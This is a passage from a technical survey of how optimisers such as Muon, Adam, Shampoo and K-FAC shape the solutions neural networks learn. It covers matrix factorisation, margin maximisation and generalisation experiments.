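With two factors and α = 0.0001, this time is 0.70 for μ = 1 and 0.21 for μ = 0.1. The weaker component reaches its target first, whereas gradient descent learns the stronger one first, with times of 4.6 and 34.5. The two singular values grow together until the one with the smaller target reaches it, and then only the other keeps growing.

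The learned matrix therefore never passes through a rank-one phase. At time 0.31, both singular values are close to 0.1 and the effective rank is 2. The effective rank then falls to 1.36, which is that of the target. Under gradient descent, the effective rank falls almost to 1 before rising to 1.36.

A smaller initialisation separates the components further in time under gradient descent, but not under Muon. Reducing α from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ adds about 0.01 to both of Muon's halfway times, so the gap between them does not change.

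Muon also removes components that the target does not contain. For μ = 0, the gradient with respect to s is s^(2N−1), which shrinks rapidly as s does, so gradient descent slows down and s never reaches zero. Muon's speed does not depend on the size of the gradient, so s falls at speed 1 and reaches zero after a time equal to its starting value. With two factors and σ starting at 0.2, Muon takes 0.45 units of time to reach zero, while gradient descent takes about 248 to bring σ down to 0.002. With four factors, Muon takes 0.67 and gradient descent about 1,860.

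Muon learns weak components early, but it does not necessarily keep components that are inconsistent with the data. Gradient descent achieves low rank mainly by delaying new components, and it is slow to remove existing ones.

Like sign descent, Muon needs a shrinking step size to settle on any of these values. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) show in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* that halving the step size at every step near the solution makes the error shrink at the same rate.

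Muon as used in practice also departs from the law for components whose gradient is less than about 0.2% of the whole gradient, because its five quintic iterations cannot bring such small singular values close to 1.

### How small constants bring back slow growth

Adam, Shampoo and K-FAC each divide g by a different quantity. Sabanayagam and Lucey simplify Adam by replacing its running averages of g and g² with their current values, which gives smoothed sign descent with z = g/(|g| + ε).

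Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018, rescales each matrix gradient using the accumulated products of past gradients with their transposes. In the aligned model, it divides g by

d = √(λ + ∫g² dt),

much as AdaGrad does for individual parameters. Here λ is a small constant that sets the starting value √λ.

K-FAC (2015) approximates natural gradient descent by multiplying each layer's gradient by the inverse of an estimated curvature matrix. In the aligned model, the curvature is σ^(2−2/N), so K-FAC divides g by σ^(2−2/N) + λ, where λ is its damping constant.

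For Adam, Shampoo and K-FAC, the time to reach a given size is the sum of two terms. The first stays finite as the initialisation shrinks to zero. The second is gradient descent's time multiplied by ε for Adam, √λ for Shampoo or λ for K-FAC. With two or more factors, gradient descent's time grows without bound as the initialisation shrinks, so the long delay eventually returns for any fixed positive ε or λ.

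The table gives the time taken to reach half the target for two factors that start with σ = 0.0001. Each method would use its own step size in practice, so only the comparison within a row matters.

| Method | Target 1 | Target 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 4.6 | 34.5 |
| Muon or sign descent | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Adam, ε = 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Adam, ε = 0.1 | 1.16 | 3.67 |
| Shampoo, √λ = 0.001 | 0.079 | 0.042 |
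| Shampoo, √λ = 0.1 | 0.54 | 3.46 |
| K-FAC, λ = 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| K-FAC, λ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 3.80 |

For Adam, the order switches at ε ≈ 0.016, far above the usual 10⁻⁸. But with more factors, ε matters at much smaller values, because the gradient for one factor contains the product of all the others. With four factors and ε = 10⁻⁸, Adam again learns the strong component first if each factor starts below about 0.00035 times the identity.

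Shampoo's growth has two stages. At first d is close to √λ and the method behaves like gradient descent with a different step size. Dividing the equation for d by the equation for σ removes time and gives an exact relation for a component that starts at α:

d = √λ + [μ(σ − α) − (σ² − α²)/2]/(2N).

Once the accumulated part dominates, d is about μσ/(2N) while σ is well above its starting value but still far below μ. The growth rate is then about 2N²·σ^(1−2/N), which no longer depends on μ. With two factors, every such component grows at a constant rate of about 8, so weak components catch up.

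The same gradient history makes components hard to remove. With two factors and √λ = 0.001, Shampoo takes a time of 1.5 to reduce a component with target zero from 0.2 to 0.002. If earlier gradients have raised d to 0.1, the same reduction takes 26. Unlike Muon, Shampoo never brings such a component to exactly zero, and neither does Adam with a positive ε.

K-FAC without damping cancels the effect of the factorisation. Each singular value σ with target μ follows dσ/dt = N(μ − σ), which is gradient descent on the matrix itself, N times as fast. All components approach their targets at the same relative speed, and those with target zero decay exponentially. With damping λ, singular values below λ^(N/(2N−2)) again grow and decay as they do under gradient descent on the factors.

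Sabanayagam and Lucey checked these laws with 2, 4 and 8 factors on a 16 × 16 target with eight nonzero singular values between 0.12 and 1. The measured growth and decay rates closely matched the formulas. Because the runs were set up to satisfy the assumptions, they confirm the algebra and show that the step sizes were small enough, but they do not test whether training reaches the aligned state by itself.

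### How the factors become aligned

Rhee and colleagues studied that question for Muon with two factors, P and Q, whose product PQᵀ must match a fully observed target. They used exact polar factors without momentum and started from small random matrices. P and Q aligned with each other and with the target early in training, and their singular values then grew at equal rates, as the aligned law predicts.

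They derived alignment rates from two very small models. When the factors are too narrow to fit the whole target, the main task is to find its leading singular vectors. The misalignment then falls like

(t/α)^(−2(1−1/k)),

where t is the training time, α is the size of the starting weights and k is the ratio between the target's two leading singular values. With k = 2, a hundredfold increase in t reduces the misalignment a hundredfold. With k = 1.1, it only roughly halves it. When the factors are wider than the target, they mainly need to align with each other, and the misalignment falls much faster, like (t/α)^(−4). If the step size is larger than α, it replaces α in both formulas.

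Experiments with 128 × 128 targets and factors with 32, 128 or 512 columns were consistent with this account. Rhee and colleagues describe their arguments as intuitive and do not claim a rigorous proof.

Even when the target fixes the product, many pairs of factors give it, and Muon and gradient descent can reach different pairs. For a single component with factor values p and q, gradient flow keeps p² − q² constant, while aligned Muon flow keeps p − q constant. Suppose p starts at 0.1, q starts at 0.3, and their product has to reach 1. Gradient flow ends at about (0.98, 1.02) and Muon at about (0.90, 1.10). If both starting values are 100 times smaller, Muon ends at about (0.999, 1.001). Both methods approach balanced factors as the starting values shrink, but Muon approaches them more slowly.

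The conservation rule for Muon holds only after alignment, so a random start can add some imbalance before then. Rhee and colleagues find that smaller starting weights shorten the phase before alignment and reduce the imbalance. They also designed a step-size schedule that aligns square or wide factors in two steps. The first step is as large as the starting weights and the second is much larger. After that, the step size halves repeatedly. In a test with 25 × 25 factors, the run converged within 16 steps.

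### Speed in theory and after tuning

Muon's equal growth rates suggest that it will do well on ill-conditioned targets, whose largest and smallest nonzero singular values are far apart. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that it does for X = UUᵀ with a fully visible target in *Preconditioning Benefits of Spectral Orthogonalization in Muon*. Their version of Muon has no momentum, computes polar factors exactly and shrinks the step size by a constant factor at each step.

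The number of steps in their theorem does not depend on the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. For gradient descent, the number of steps grows at least in proportion to κ. The theorem requires a suitable starting point and a first step size scaled to a known bound on the largest eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, U has at least as many columns as rows and the step size halves at each step, 32 steps guarantee an error below 10⁻⁶ in the spectral norm.

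Ma and colleagues also prove that sign descent can need at least (κ − 1)/4 steps to reach a sufficiently small error, even from a start near the solution. This is consistent with the aligned model, in which sign descent and Muon follow the same law, because the bound holds for a specially chosen target and start. When the singular vectors do not line up with the coordinate axes, sign descent loses its equal growth rates. Ma and colleagues describe their result as an advantage over Adam, but the proof covers only sign descent, which lacks Adam's running averages and stabiliser.

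Parviz, Mishne and Cloninger (2026), in *Reassessing Muon for Matrix Factorization*, tested whether the advantage remains after tuning. They compared Muon with gradient descent, sign descent and AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. The problems included factorising a fully visible matrix, completing a matrix from 20% of its entries, and factorising a matrix into factors with no negative entries. For each problem and optimiser, they searched 20 or 25 step sizes, with up to 3,000 steps per run and three random seeds. Muon used momentum of 0.95 and five Newton–Schulz iterations. The table shows some of the final losses after tuning.

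| Problem | Muon | AdamW | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation, κ = 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Factorisation, κ = 625 | 9.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13 |
| Completion, κ = 1 | 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Completion, κ = 625 | 0.0098 | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Non-negative factors, rank 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0061 | 0.48 |
| Non-negative factors, rank 50 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.1 |

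On ordinary factorisation, Muon beats gradient descent only at the highest condition number, and AdamW beats Muon throughout. Muon and AdamW perform similarly on matrix completion. Muon does best in most tests with non-negative factors, but AdamW matches Muon's loss when the target is a smooth Gaussian kernel matrix.

The step size mattered more than the choice of optimiser. For matrix factorisation and completion, changing the step size altered the final loss by a median of about 11 orders of magnitude. In nearly all of the 19 settings, the optimisers ranked differently at a common default step size than they did after tuning.

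The theorem and the experiments are compatible. Muon's advantage over gradient descent at κ = 625 is in line with Ma and colleagues' result, and a tuned AdamW could do better still without contradicting their theorem. Ma and colleagues' step sizes shrink steadily from the start, whereas Parviz and colleagues lowered the step size only when progress stalled. Since the step size limits how close Muon can get to the solution, Parviz and colleagues' schedule may explain part of Muon's higher final loss. The approximate polar factor cannot be the whole explanation, because Muon with an exact polar factor and no momentum also did worse than AdamW on most targets in another of their tests, with κ = 10,000.

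### Which solution training selects

When many matrices fit the data, the optimiser can also change which one training reaches. For the single measurement A = diag(2, 1) with target 1, the solution found by gradient descent on two factors approaches diag(0.5, 0), the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, as the initialisation shrinks towards zero.

Suppose we use ideal Muon instead and start all factors at the same multiple of the identity. The measurement pushes both diagonal entries up, and Muon's update does not depend on how strongly. The product therefore stays a multiple of the identity and ends at diag(1/3, 1/3), for any small starting multiple and any number of factors. This is the exact fit with the smallest spectral norm, but its nuclear norm is a third above the minimum. Its effective rank is 2, the highest possible, so the preference for low rank disappears in this example.

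A stabiliser can restore the order of learning without restoring the low-rank solution. With ε = 0.02 and the product starting at 0.0001 times the identity, smoothed sign descent learns the stronger component first when the whole target diag(1, 0.1) is observed. With the single measurement, however, it ends at about diag(0.35, 0.29). It reaches a nearly low-rank solution, about diag(0.5, 0.0001), when ε is raised to 0.1 and the factors start at 10⁻⁸ times the identity. For ε = 0.01, a similar result requires the factors to start below 10⁻⁴⁰ times the identity.

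Natural gradient descent can also lose the preference for low-rank solutions. Sabanayagam and Lucey cite a 2021 result by Kerekes and others on matrix completion with deep factorisations. Under certain conditions on the model, natural gradient flow changes the product of the factors exactly as training the matrix directly would. The missing entries then keep their starting values, so the factorisation does nothing to fill them in.

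In matrix sensing experiments by Beneventano and colleagues, Muon reached solutions with nuclear norms well above the minimum. On ten small random problems, the norm was between 1.29 and 2.02 times the minimum, with a mean of 1.59. On a larger problem, with 50 measurements of a 20 × 20 matrix, it was 20.3, compared with a minimum of 14.1. In all ten small problems, the singular values of Muon's solution were also more equal than those of the minimum-norm solution.

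However, these experiments used a single, unfactorised weight matrix. Gradient descent on such a matrix does not minimise the nuclear norm either, since when started from zero it finds the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm. The gap therefore does not show how Muon affects the low-rank preference that factorisation creates. Beneventano and colleagues also report that gradient descent with its steps rescaled to match Muon's did not reproduce Muon's behaviour, but they give no figures for that comparison.

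Sabanayagam and Lucey trained factors on an underdetermined problem. The true matrix was 64 × 64 with rank 8, and the data were 32 random inputs with their exact outputs. The model had four factors, each starting at 0.1 times an orthogonal matrix. They tuned gradient descent, Adam without running averages, Muon, Shampoo and K-FAC to reach similar training losses within 5,000 steps.

All five ended with nearly identical singular values, but gradient descent learned them one after another, Adam did so with shorter delays, and Muon learned them almost together. Because the factors were not aligned with the target, these results are better evidence for the predicted order of learning than the 16 × 16 runs.

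But this problem is a weak test of an optimiser's implicit bias. Let W be any exact fit and let Π be the orthogonal projection onto the span of the 32 inputs. The data determine W on that span, so WΠ is the same matrix for every exact fit. WΠ also fits the data, and multiplying by Π cannot increase any singular value. So WΠ has the smallest nuclear, Frobenius and spectral norms and the lowest rank of any exact fit. Optimisers with different implicit biases could therefore all end near it.

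Matrix completion can distinguish these preferences, because filling in missing entries to lower the rank may raise the Frobenius norm. Parviz and colleagues ran Muon, AdamW and gradient descent on matrix completion with 100 × 100 factors, which place no limit on the rank. The final losses were 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, respectively. The loss covers only the visible 20% of the entries, so the three methods could reach similar losses even if they filled in the other 80% differently.

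## What the results say about trained neural networks

Practical neural networks are nonlinear, so few of the theorems on linear models and matrix factorisation apply to them directly. For classification, a weaker form of the largest-margin result holds for many deep networks. Under a squared-type loss, there is no general formula for the implicit regularisation, even with a single nonlinear unit. Experiments show that networks trained with different optimisers can reach similar losses but learn different things, although some of the reported differences are only in training speed.

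### Margins in homogeneous networks

Many networks apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), at each hidden unit. If such a network has no bias terms (constants added inside the units) and no skip connections (shortcuts past a layer), multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᵏ, where k is the number of layers. A model with this property is called homogeneous of order k. A linear classifier has order 1, and a product of N factors has order N.

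Let θ be the vector of all parameters and qₙ(θ) the score of training example n, which is positive when the example is classified correctly. The margin is the smallest score divided by ‖θ‖ᵏ, and it stays the same when θ is rescaled. Maximising the margin is equivalent to minimising ½‖θ‖² subject to every score being at least 1.

A vector θ that satisfies these constraints is a stationary point, or KKT point, of the problem if

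θ = Σₙ λₙ∇qₙ(θ),

where no λₙ is negative and λₙ is zero for every example with a score above 1. For a linear classifier, ∇qₙ is the input xₙ, and this is the support-vector condition that identifies the largest margin. For a deep network the problem is not convex, so the largest margin satisfies the condition, but other points can satisfy it too.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, study gradient flow on exponential-type losses. They assume that at some time the loss falls low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the margin never decreases, the loss tends to zero, and θ grows without bound. Every limit direction of θ is the direction of a stationary point of the margin-maximisation problem. The theorem covers ReLU networks under gradient flow, but for gradient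 descent with finite steps it requires a smooth network.

Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, extend the result to steepest descent in any norm, again with infinitely small steps. The limit is then a stationary point of the margin problem in the optimiser's own norm. Their proof that the smoothed margin cannot fall is short. For the exponential loss L, homogeneity gives ⟨θ, ∇qₙ⟩ = k·qₙ, so

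⟨θ, −∇L⟩ = k Σₙ e^(−qₙ)qₙ ≥ k·L·ln(1/L),

because every score is at least ln(1/L). The left-hand side is at most ‖θ‖·‖∇L‖*. Steepest descent lowers the loss at the rate ‖∇L‖*², so ln ln(1/L) grows at the rate ‖∇L‖*²/(L ln(1/L)), which is at least k‖∇L‖*/‖θ‖. Meanwhile ‖θ‖ grows at most at the rate ‖∇L‖*, so k ln‖θ‖ cannot grow faster than ln ln(1/L). The smoothed margin, ln(1/L)/‖θ‖ᵏ, therefore never falls.

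The margin can grow very slowly in practice. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs. With a constant step size, the margin reached about 0.00018. With a step size that increased as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012, but by then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far smaller than any positive number standard floating-point arithmetic can represent. Longer training also meant that an image had to be changed more before the network misclassified it.

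### A stationary point can have a poor margin

A network with two hidden units shows how far a stationary point can be from the best solution. Its output is

v₁·max(0, ⟨w₁, x⟩) + v₂·max(0, ⟨w₂, x⟩),

and the training inputs are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), both with a positive label. The first unit can classify both alone. With w₁ = (0, 1), v₁ = 1 and the second unit at zero, both scores are 1 and ‖θ‖² is 2, so the ℓ2 margin is 0.5. If instead one unit points along (3, 1) and the other along (−3, 1), scores of 1 need only ‖θ‖² = 1.26. The margin is then 0.79, the largest possible.

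Suppose w₂ starts at (0, −1). The second unit then outputs zero on both training inputs, so its gradient is zero and it never changes. If w₁ starts near (0, 1) with v₁ positive, gradient flow makes the first unit grow along (0, 1), and the margin tends to 0.5.

This limit is a stationary point but not a local optimum, because adding a tiny second unit along (3, 1) and slightly adjusting the first would raise the margin. Tsilivis and colleagues credit Vardi and others (2022) with identifying other cases in which stationary points of the ℓ2 problem are not locally optimal. Lyu and Li suggest that convergence to stationary points may be the most one can prove without further assumptions about the network.

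### Adam and Muon on homogeneous networks

For linear classifiers, Adam without a stabiliser reaches the largest ℓ∞ margin, and Muon with an exact polar factor reaches the largest spectral-norm margin. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove that in deeper models both methods converge to stationary points of the corresponding margin problems. For a network with several weight matrices, the norm in Muon's margin problem is the largest of the matrices' spectral norms.

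In practice, Muon usually trains the weight matrices while Adam trains the remaining parameters. The combined norm is then the larger of the ℓ∞ norm of Adam's parameters and the largest spectral norm among Muon's matrices, where the spectral norm is multiplied by the ratio of Adam's step size to Muon's. Changing this ratio therefore changes the margin problem associated with the limit.

The theorems use continuous-time versions of the methods and require step sizes that shrink faster than t^(1/k − 1) (1/√t for a two-layer network) but still have an infinite total. With such a schedule, as in the linear case, the averaged gradient eventually points in nearly the same direction as the current one. The proofs also assume that the direction of θ converges and that the limit has a positive margin. Ji and Telgarsky proved directional convergence in 2020 for gradient descent on a broad class of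 homogeneous networks, but there is no such proof for Adam or Muon.

The network must also be smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows squared ReLU. Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks with each of these activations to classify 2,048 MNIST digits as even or odd. They stopped training at a logistic loss of 10⁻⁸ and repeated each run with ten random seeds. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest ℓ2 margin, Muon the largest margin in its own norm, and Adam and Signum the largest ℓ∞ margins. The optimisers therefore reached different solutions at the same loss, as the theory predicts.

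Adam reached a smaller ℓ∞ margin than Signum, which is consistent with Adam resembling sign descent less closely. The experiment used a stabiliser of 10⁻²⁰ because the usual 10⁻⁸ would not have been negligible at such a low loss. The optimisers ranked in a similar order for ReLU networks. Gronich and Vardi show that their proof would also cover these networks if the suitably rescaled gradients of the scores converged during training, but this condition appeared to fail in their ReLU runs.

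### Squared error and a single ReLU unit

Under the squared error, sometimes no simple rule describes which solution training reaches, even for a model with one nonlinear unit. In *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) study gradient flow on a model that applies a function σ to ⟨w, x⟩. If σ is strictly increasing, the span argument still works, so if training reaches an exact fit, it reaches the exact fit closest to the starting point.

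ReLU is not strictly increasing, because its output is zero for every negative input. An example with target zero can therefore stop affecting training partway through. Vardi and Shamir use three examples:

| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

For every positive γ, the exact fits are the vectors (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 1, and the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm is (5, −1, 0). Gradient flow from zero first makes w₂ positive. The third example then has a positive output, which pushes w₃ below zero. Later w₂ turns negative, the third example's output becomes zero, and w₃ stops changing. Training ends with s near −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

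Suppose training always reached a point that minimised some function R(w) among the exact fits. Since the exact fits are the same for all three values of γ, R would have to be equal at the three end points. Vardi and Shamir extend this argument to prove that R must be constant except possibly at zero, so it cannot favour one nonzero solution over another.

The result rules out an exact rule that depends only on the parameters, but an approximate one is still possible. Vardi and Shamir also prove that when gradient flow on a ReLU unit starts at zero and converges to an exact fit, the ℓ2 norm of that fit is at most twice the minimum. In the example with γ = 5, the norm exceeds the minimum by less than 0.1%. The result also leaves open a rule that depends on both the parameters and the training data.

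Adding a trained output weight v to a single ReLU neuron gives the simplest two-layer ReLU network, v·max(0, ⟨w, x⟩). Gradient flow keeps v² − ‖w‖² constant, so v² and ‖w‖² stay nearly equal if training starts near zero. Vardi and Shamir prove that no function of the parameters can capture any implicit regularisation in this model beyond this balance. A general formula for two-layer ReLU networks would have to cover this case, so it could not be a norm or a measure of sparsity.

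### Tasks with shared structure

To show that an optimiser changes the solution and not only the training speed, an experiment has to reach a similar training loss with each optimiser and then find a difference between the models. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) does this with a task that has seven input sources and seven output sources. Each input source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 differently. Each number has one target vector, which the network must produce whichever sources are used. All inputs pass through a shared 64 × 64 layer, and training covers only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output source.

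Stochastic gradient descent and Muon (run without momentum and with exact polar factors) both fitted the training data perfectly but reached different solutions. The model trained with gradient descent also gave the right answers on the 35 unseen combinations, and its shared layer had an approximate rank of 4, which is all the task requires. The model trained with Muon failed on the unseen combinations, and its shared layer had a much higher effective rank.

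In a second task, a two-layer transformer with two attention heads in each layer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The model trained with gradient descent could also count in steps of −2, which were not in its training data, nearly as well as in steps of 2. The model trained with Muon did poorly on steps of −2. The gradient descent model relied mainly on one head, while the Muon model used both more evenly.

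Learning weak features more slowly helps only in some cases. In a third experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the digit, and tested a convolutional network on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent reached the higher peak accuracy because it learned the digit's shape first. When the pixel was bright, gradient descent learned the pixel first, and Muon did better. On images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit, the final model trained with gradient descent more often classified by shape, and the one trained with Muon more often classified by the pixel.

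These are small problems designed to favour models that learn shared structure. They show that Muon's more even learning can harm generalisation, but not that it does so in large language models. Dragutinović and colleagues also note that nobody yet knows how to train models at that scale reliably with plain stochastic gradient descent, so the same comparison is hard to make there.

### Batch size and rank under Muon

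With exact gradients, Muon learns strong and weak components at the same rate. Jacobs and Burkholz show that noise from small batches can restore part of the order seen under gradient descent. As with sign descent, large noise makes the average update nearly proportional to the gradient. For two aligned factors, a singular value σ with target μ follows

dσ/dt = √σ·(μ − σ)

after a change of time scale that is the same for all components. From a start of 0.0001, a component with target 1 reaches half its target at time 1.74, and one with target 0.1 at time 5.37. The stronger component now comes first, but shrinking the start to zero only moves these times to 1.76 and 5.57. Under gradient descent, the gap would grow without limit.

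Jacobs and Burkholz also trained larger models with Muon at several batch sizes. For DeiT-small, an image transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank at every step size they tested. The effective rank of the matrix product that determines the attention scores rose by about 42% from the smallest to the largest batch.

For a language model with 162 million parameters, the effect was much smaller. At a fixed step size, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6%, from 42,928 to 43,182. When the step size grew in proportion to the batch size, the increase was 0.3%. Every run used 3.2 billion tokens, so runs with larger batches took fewer steps. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of noise from the effect of the number of steps.

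Muon was also trained on small batches in the task with seven sources, and it still did poorly. Whether noise restores an order of learning that helps generalisation may depend on the noise's size and structure. The model of Jacobs and Burkholz simplifies the noise by treating it as independent across directions.

### Learning facts at different speeds

Some comparisons show a difference only in speed. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (Li, Di and colleagues, 2026) analyses a small attention model that learns facts such as "the capital of France is Paris". Each fact combines one of S subjects with one of R relations, and all combinations are equally common. If there are more subjects than relations, each subject appears less often than each relation.

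Gradient flow learns the information about relations first. With S subjects and R relations, it takes √(S/R) times as long to reach the same accuracy for subjects, up to logarithmic factors. With 64 subjects and 16 relations, the measured ratio was about 2 for gradient flow and close to 1 for Muon. Gradient flow also slows down late in training, with error proportional to 1/(T ln T) after training time T, whereas Muon's error shrinks exponentially in a power of T.

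The order in which sign descent, a stand-in for Adam, learns subjects and relations depends on the vectors that represent the words. With some vectors it learns both at about the same time, with others it learns relations much earlier, and with still others it learns subjects first. Rotating all the vectors together does not change how gradient descent or Muon learns.

Gradient flow and Muon both eventually learn all the facts in this model, so the results show a difference in the speed and order of learning, not in the final solution. This difference still matters if training stops early, because gradient flow then leaves more of the subject information unlearned. The results also do not contradict Muon's failures on tasks with shared structure, because Li and colleagues test recall of facts the model trained on, whereas Dragutinović and colleagues test combinations that training never includes.

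Li and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Wang and others of a linear memory in which some facts are much rarer than others. Muon learned the rare facts more effectively, while Adam's results could again depend strongly on the vectors used. Muon could have this advantage because it learns common and rare facts at more similar speeds, even if fully trained models would not differ.

### Switching optimisers after pretraining

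Language models usually go through long pretraining, then fine-tuning on a narrower data set. Qu and colleagues used fine-tuning to test whether Adam and Muon produce different models. They pretrained two models with 561 million parameters on about 11 billion tokens, one with each optimiser, and tuned Adam so that both models had similar benchmark scores. They then fine-tuned each model on Wikipedia text, once with Adam and once with Muon. The table gives the best perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning.

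| Pretraining | Fine-tuned parameters | Fine-tuning with Muon | Fine-tuning with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | All | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Adam | All | 0.719 | 0.710 |
| Muon | LoRA | 0.719 | 0.733 |
| Adam | LoRA | 0.723 | 0.721 |

Each model did best when fine-tuned with the optimiser that had pretrained it, which a difference in speed alone would not explain. The attention weight matrices also had a higher stable rank after pretraining with Muon, which means that their singular values were more equal. The two optimisers had therefore produced different models with similar scores, although neither had reached a global minimum.

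LoRA, the method in the last two rows, freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a low-rank matrix added to each of them. It reduced the penalty for switching optimisers by 39% for the model pretrained with Muon and by 78% for the one pretrained with Adam. Qu and colleagues conclude that a mismatched optimiser disrupts what the model has learned, and that smaller changes to the weights limit the damage. The best step size was smaller after a switch, which is consistent with this conclusion.

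The disadvantage was larger for Llama 2-7B, an existing model with 7 billion parameters, pretrained with Adam. Fine-tuning all its parameters for mathematics gave an accuracy of 61.7% with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. A more accurate approximation of the polar factor raised Muon's result only to 57.9%. With LoRA, both optimisers reached about 59.6%. On commonsense questions, their results hardly differed even without LoRA.

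Qu and colleagues attribute the mismatch to Adam's tendency to keep the largest entry small and Muon's tendency to keep the spectral norm small. Their theorem on this point covers linear regression with a single input, so it supports the explanation only by analogy. The measurements show that the pretrained weights differ, but not that these two norms are the reason.

### Choosing an optimiser for its solutions

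Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should choose and design optimisers based on the kind of solution each one favours, even if training is somewhat slower. They also argue that the functions a network can represent are a poor guide to what it will learn, because an optimiser may reach only some of them.

In one example, a network with a single hidden layer learned three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels in a different order. Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than stochastic gradient descent or AdamW did, and its hidden layer had a lower effective rank, even though all three started from the same weights. This suggests that the optimisers reached different solutions, but the runs were stopped based on their test error rather than at a common training loss.

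The lower rank is not what we would expect from the factorisation results, because on aligned factors Shampoo shortens the delay between learning strong and weak components and so weakens the usual preference for low rank. However, the experiment measured the rank of the hidden layer's outputs rather than of a weight matrix, and those outputs also depend on the data and the nonlinear units.

A further example concerns sparse networks. An existing method replaces each weight w by φ|φ|^(a−1), with a above 1, and trains φ. Pascanu and colleagues propose leaving the model unchanged and instead multiplying each gradient entry by |w|^β, which also slows down small weights. By the chain rule, gradient flow on φ moves w according to

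dw/dt = −a²|w|^(2−2/a)·∂L/∂w,

so β = 2 − 2/a gives the same path apart from its speed. This is the growth law for a product of a factors. Pascanu and colleagues describe the two approaches as having identical dynamics, but that is exact only for infinitely small steps.

Pascanu and colleagues discuss the objection that, if a change of parameters can have the same effect as a change of optimiser, there is no obvious reason to build the preference into the optimiser. They answer that one choice can be much more convenient than the other. For instance, a user fine-tuning an existing model usually cannot change its architecture but can still change the optimiser.

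### Generalisation without gradient descent

If the optimiser's preference explains why large networks predict well, then removing the optimiser should harm their predictions. Researchers can test this by drawing random parameters until a draw fits the training data. The volume hypothesis holds that most parameters drawn this way generalise well. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies this hypothesis for matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a few measurements.

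Random drawing provably generalises worse as the factors become wider. In the limit, the fitted matrix predicts new measurements no better than a random draw that ignores the training data. The theorem covers linear factorisations and those with certain nonlinear functions between the factors, such as tanh. Since gradient descent from a small start is known to generalise well in some of these problems, good generalisation in those cases depends on the optimiser.

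In a linear model with Gaussian draws, width has this effect because each entry of the product is a sum over the columns of a factor. As the number of columns grows, the entries behave more like independent Gaussian numbers, so fixing some of them constrains the rest less. Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 1 and 2 in its first row and 2 at the start of its second, with the last entry missing. When the factors are very wide, the missing entry is still centred on zero across the draws that fit, although a rank-one completion requires a 4.

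Greater depth has the opposite effect. For linear factorisations with Gaussian draws, rescaled so that the product has norm one, Alexander and colleagues prove that random drawing generalises better as the number of factors grows, and perfectly in the limit. The singular values of a product of many random matrices tend to differ greatly in size, so a typical draw is close to low rank. The deep architecture therefore favours low-rank solutions by itself, whereas a shallow model needs gradient descent to find them. Their experiments confirmed both effects, and gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth they tried.

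Tests on ordinary neural networks have produced conflicting results. Alexander and colleagues report that Chiang and others found random drawing about as good as gradient descent, and better in wider networks. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in those experiments. In their own tests, gradient descent generalised better than random drawing, and greater width helped only gradient descent.

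Even when the choice of optimiser matters, its effect may not be expressible as a preference for certain solutions. Vardi and Shamir cite Dauber and others (2020) and Suggala and others (2018), who constructed convex problems that show this. On some of them, variants of gradient descent do not reach the solution closest to the start, and on others no reasonable implicit regulariser can explain the outcome. In such cases, explaining why a model predicts well requires considering the algorithm and the data together, as it did for Wilson and colleagues' classification problem.
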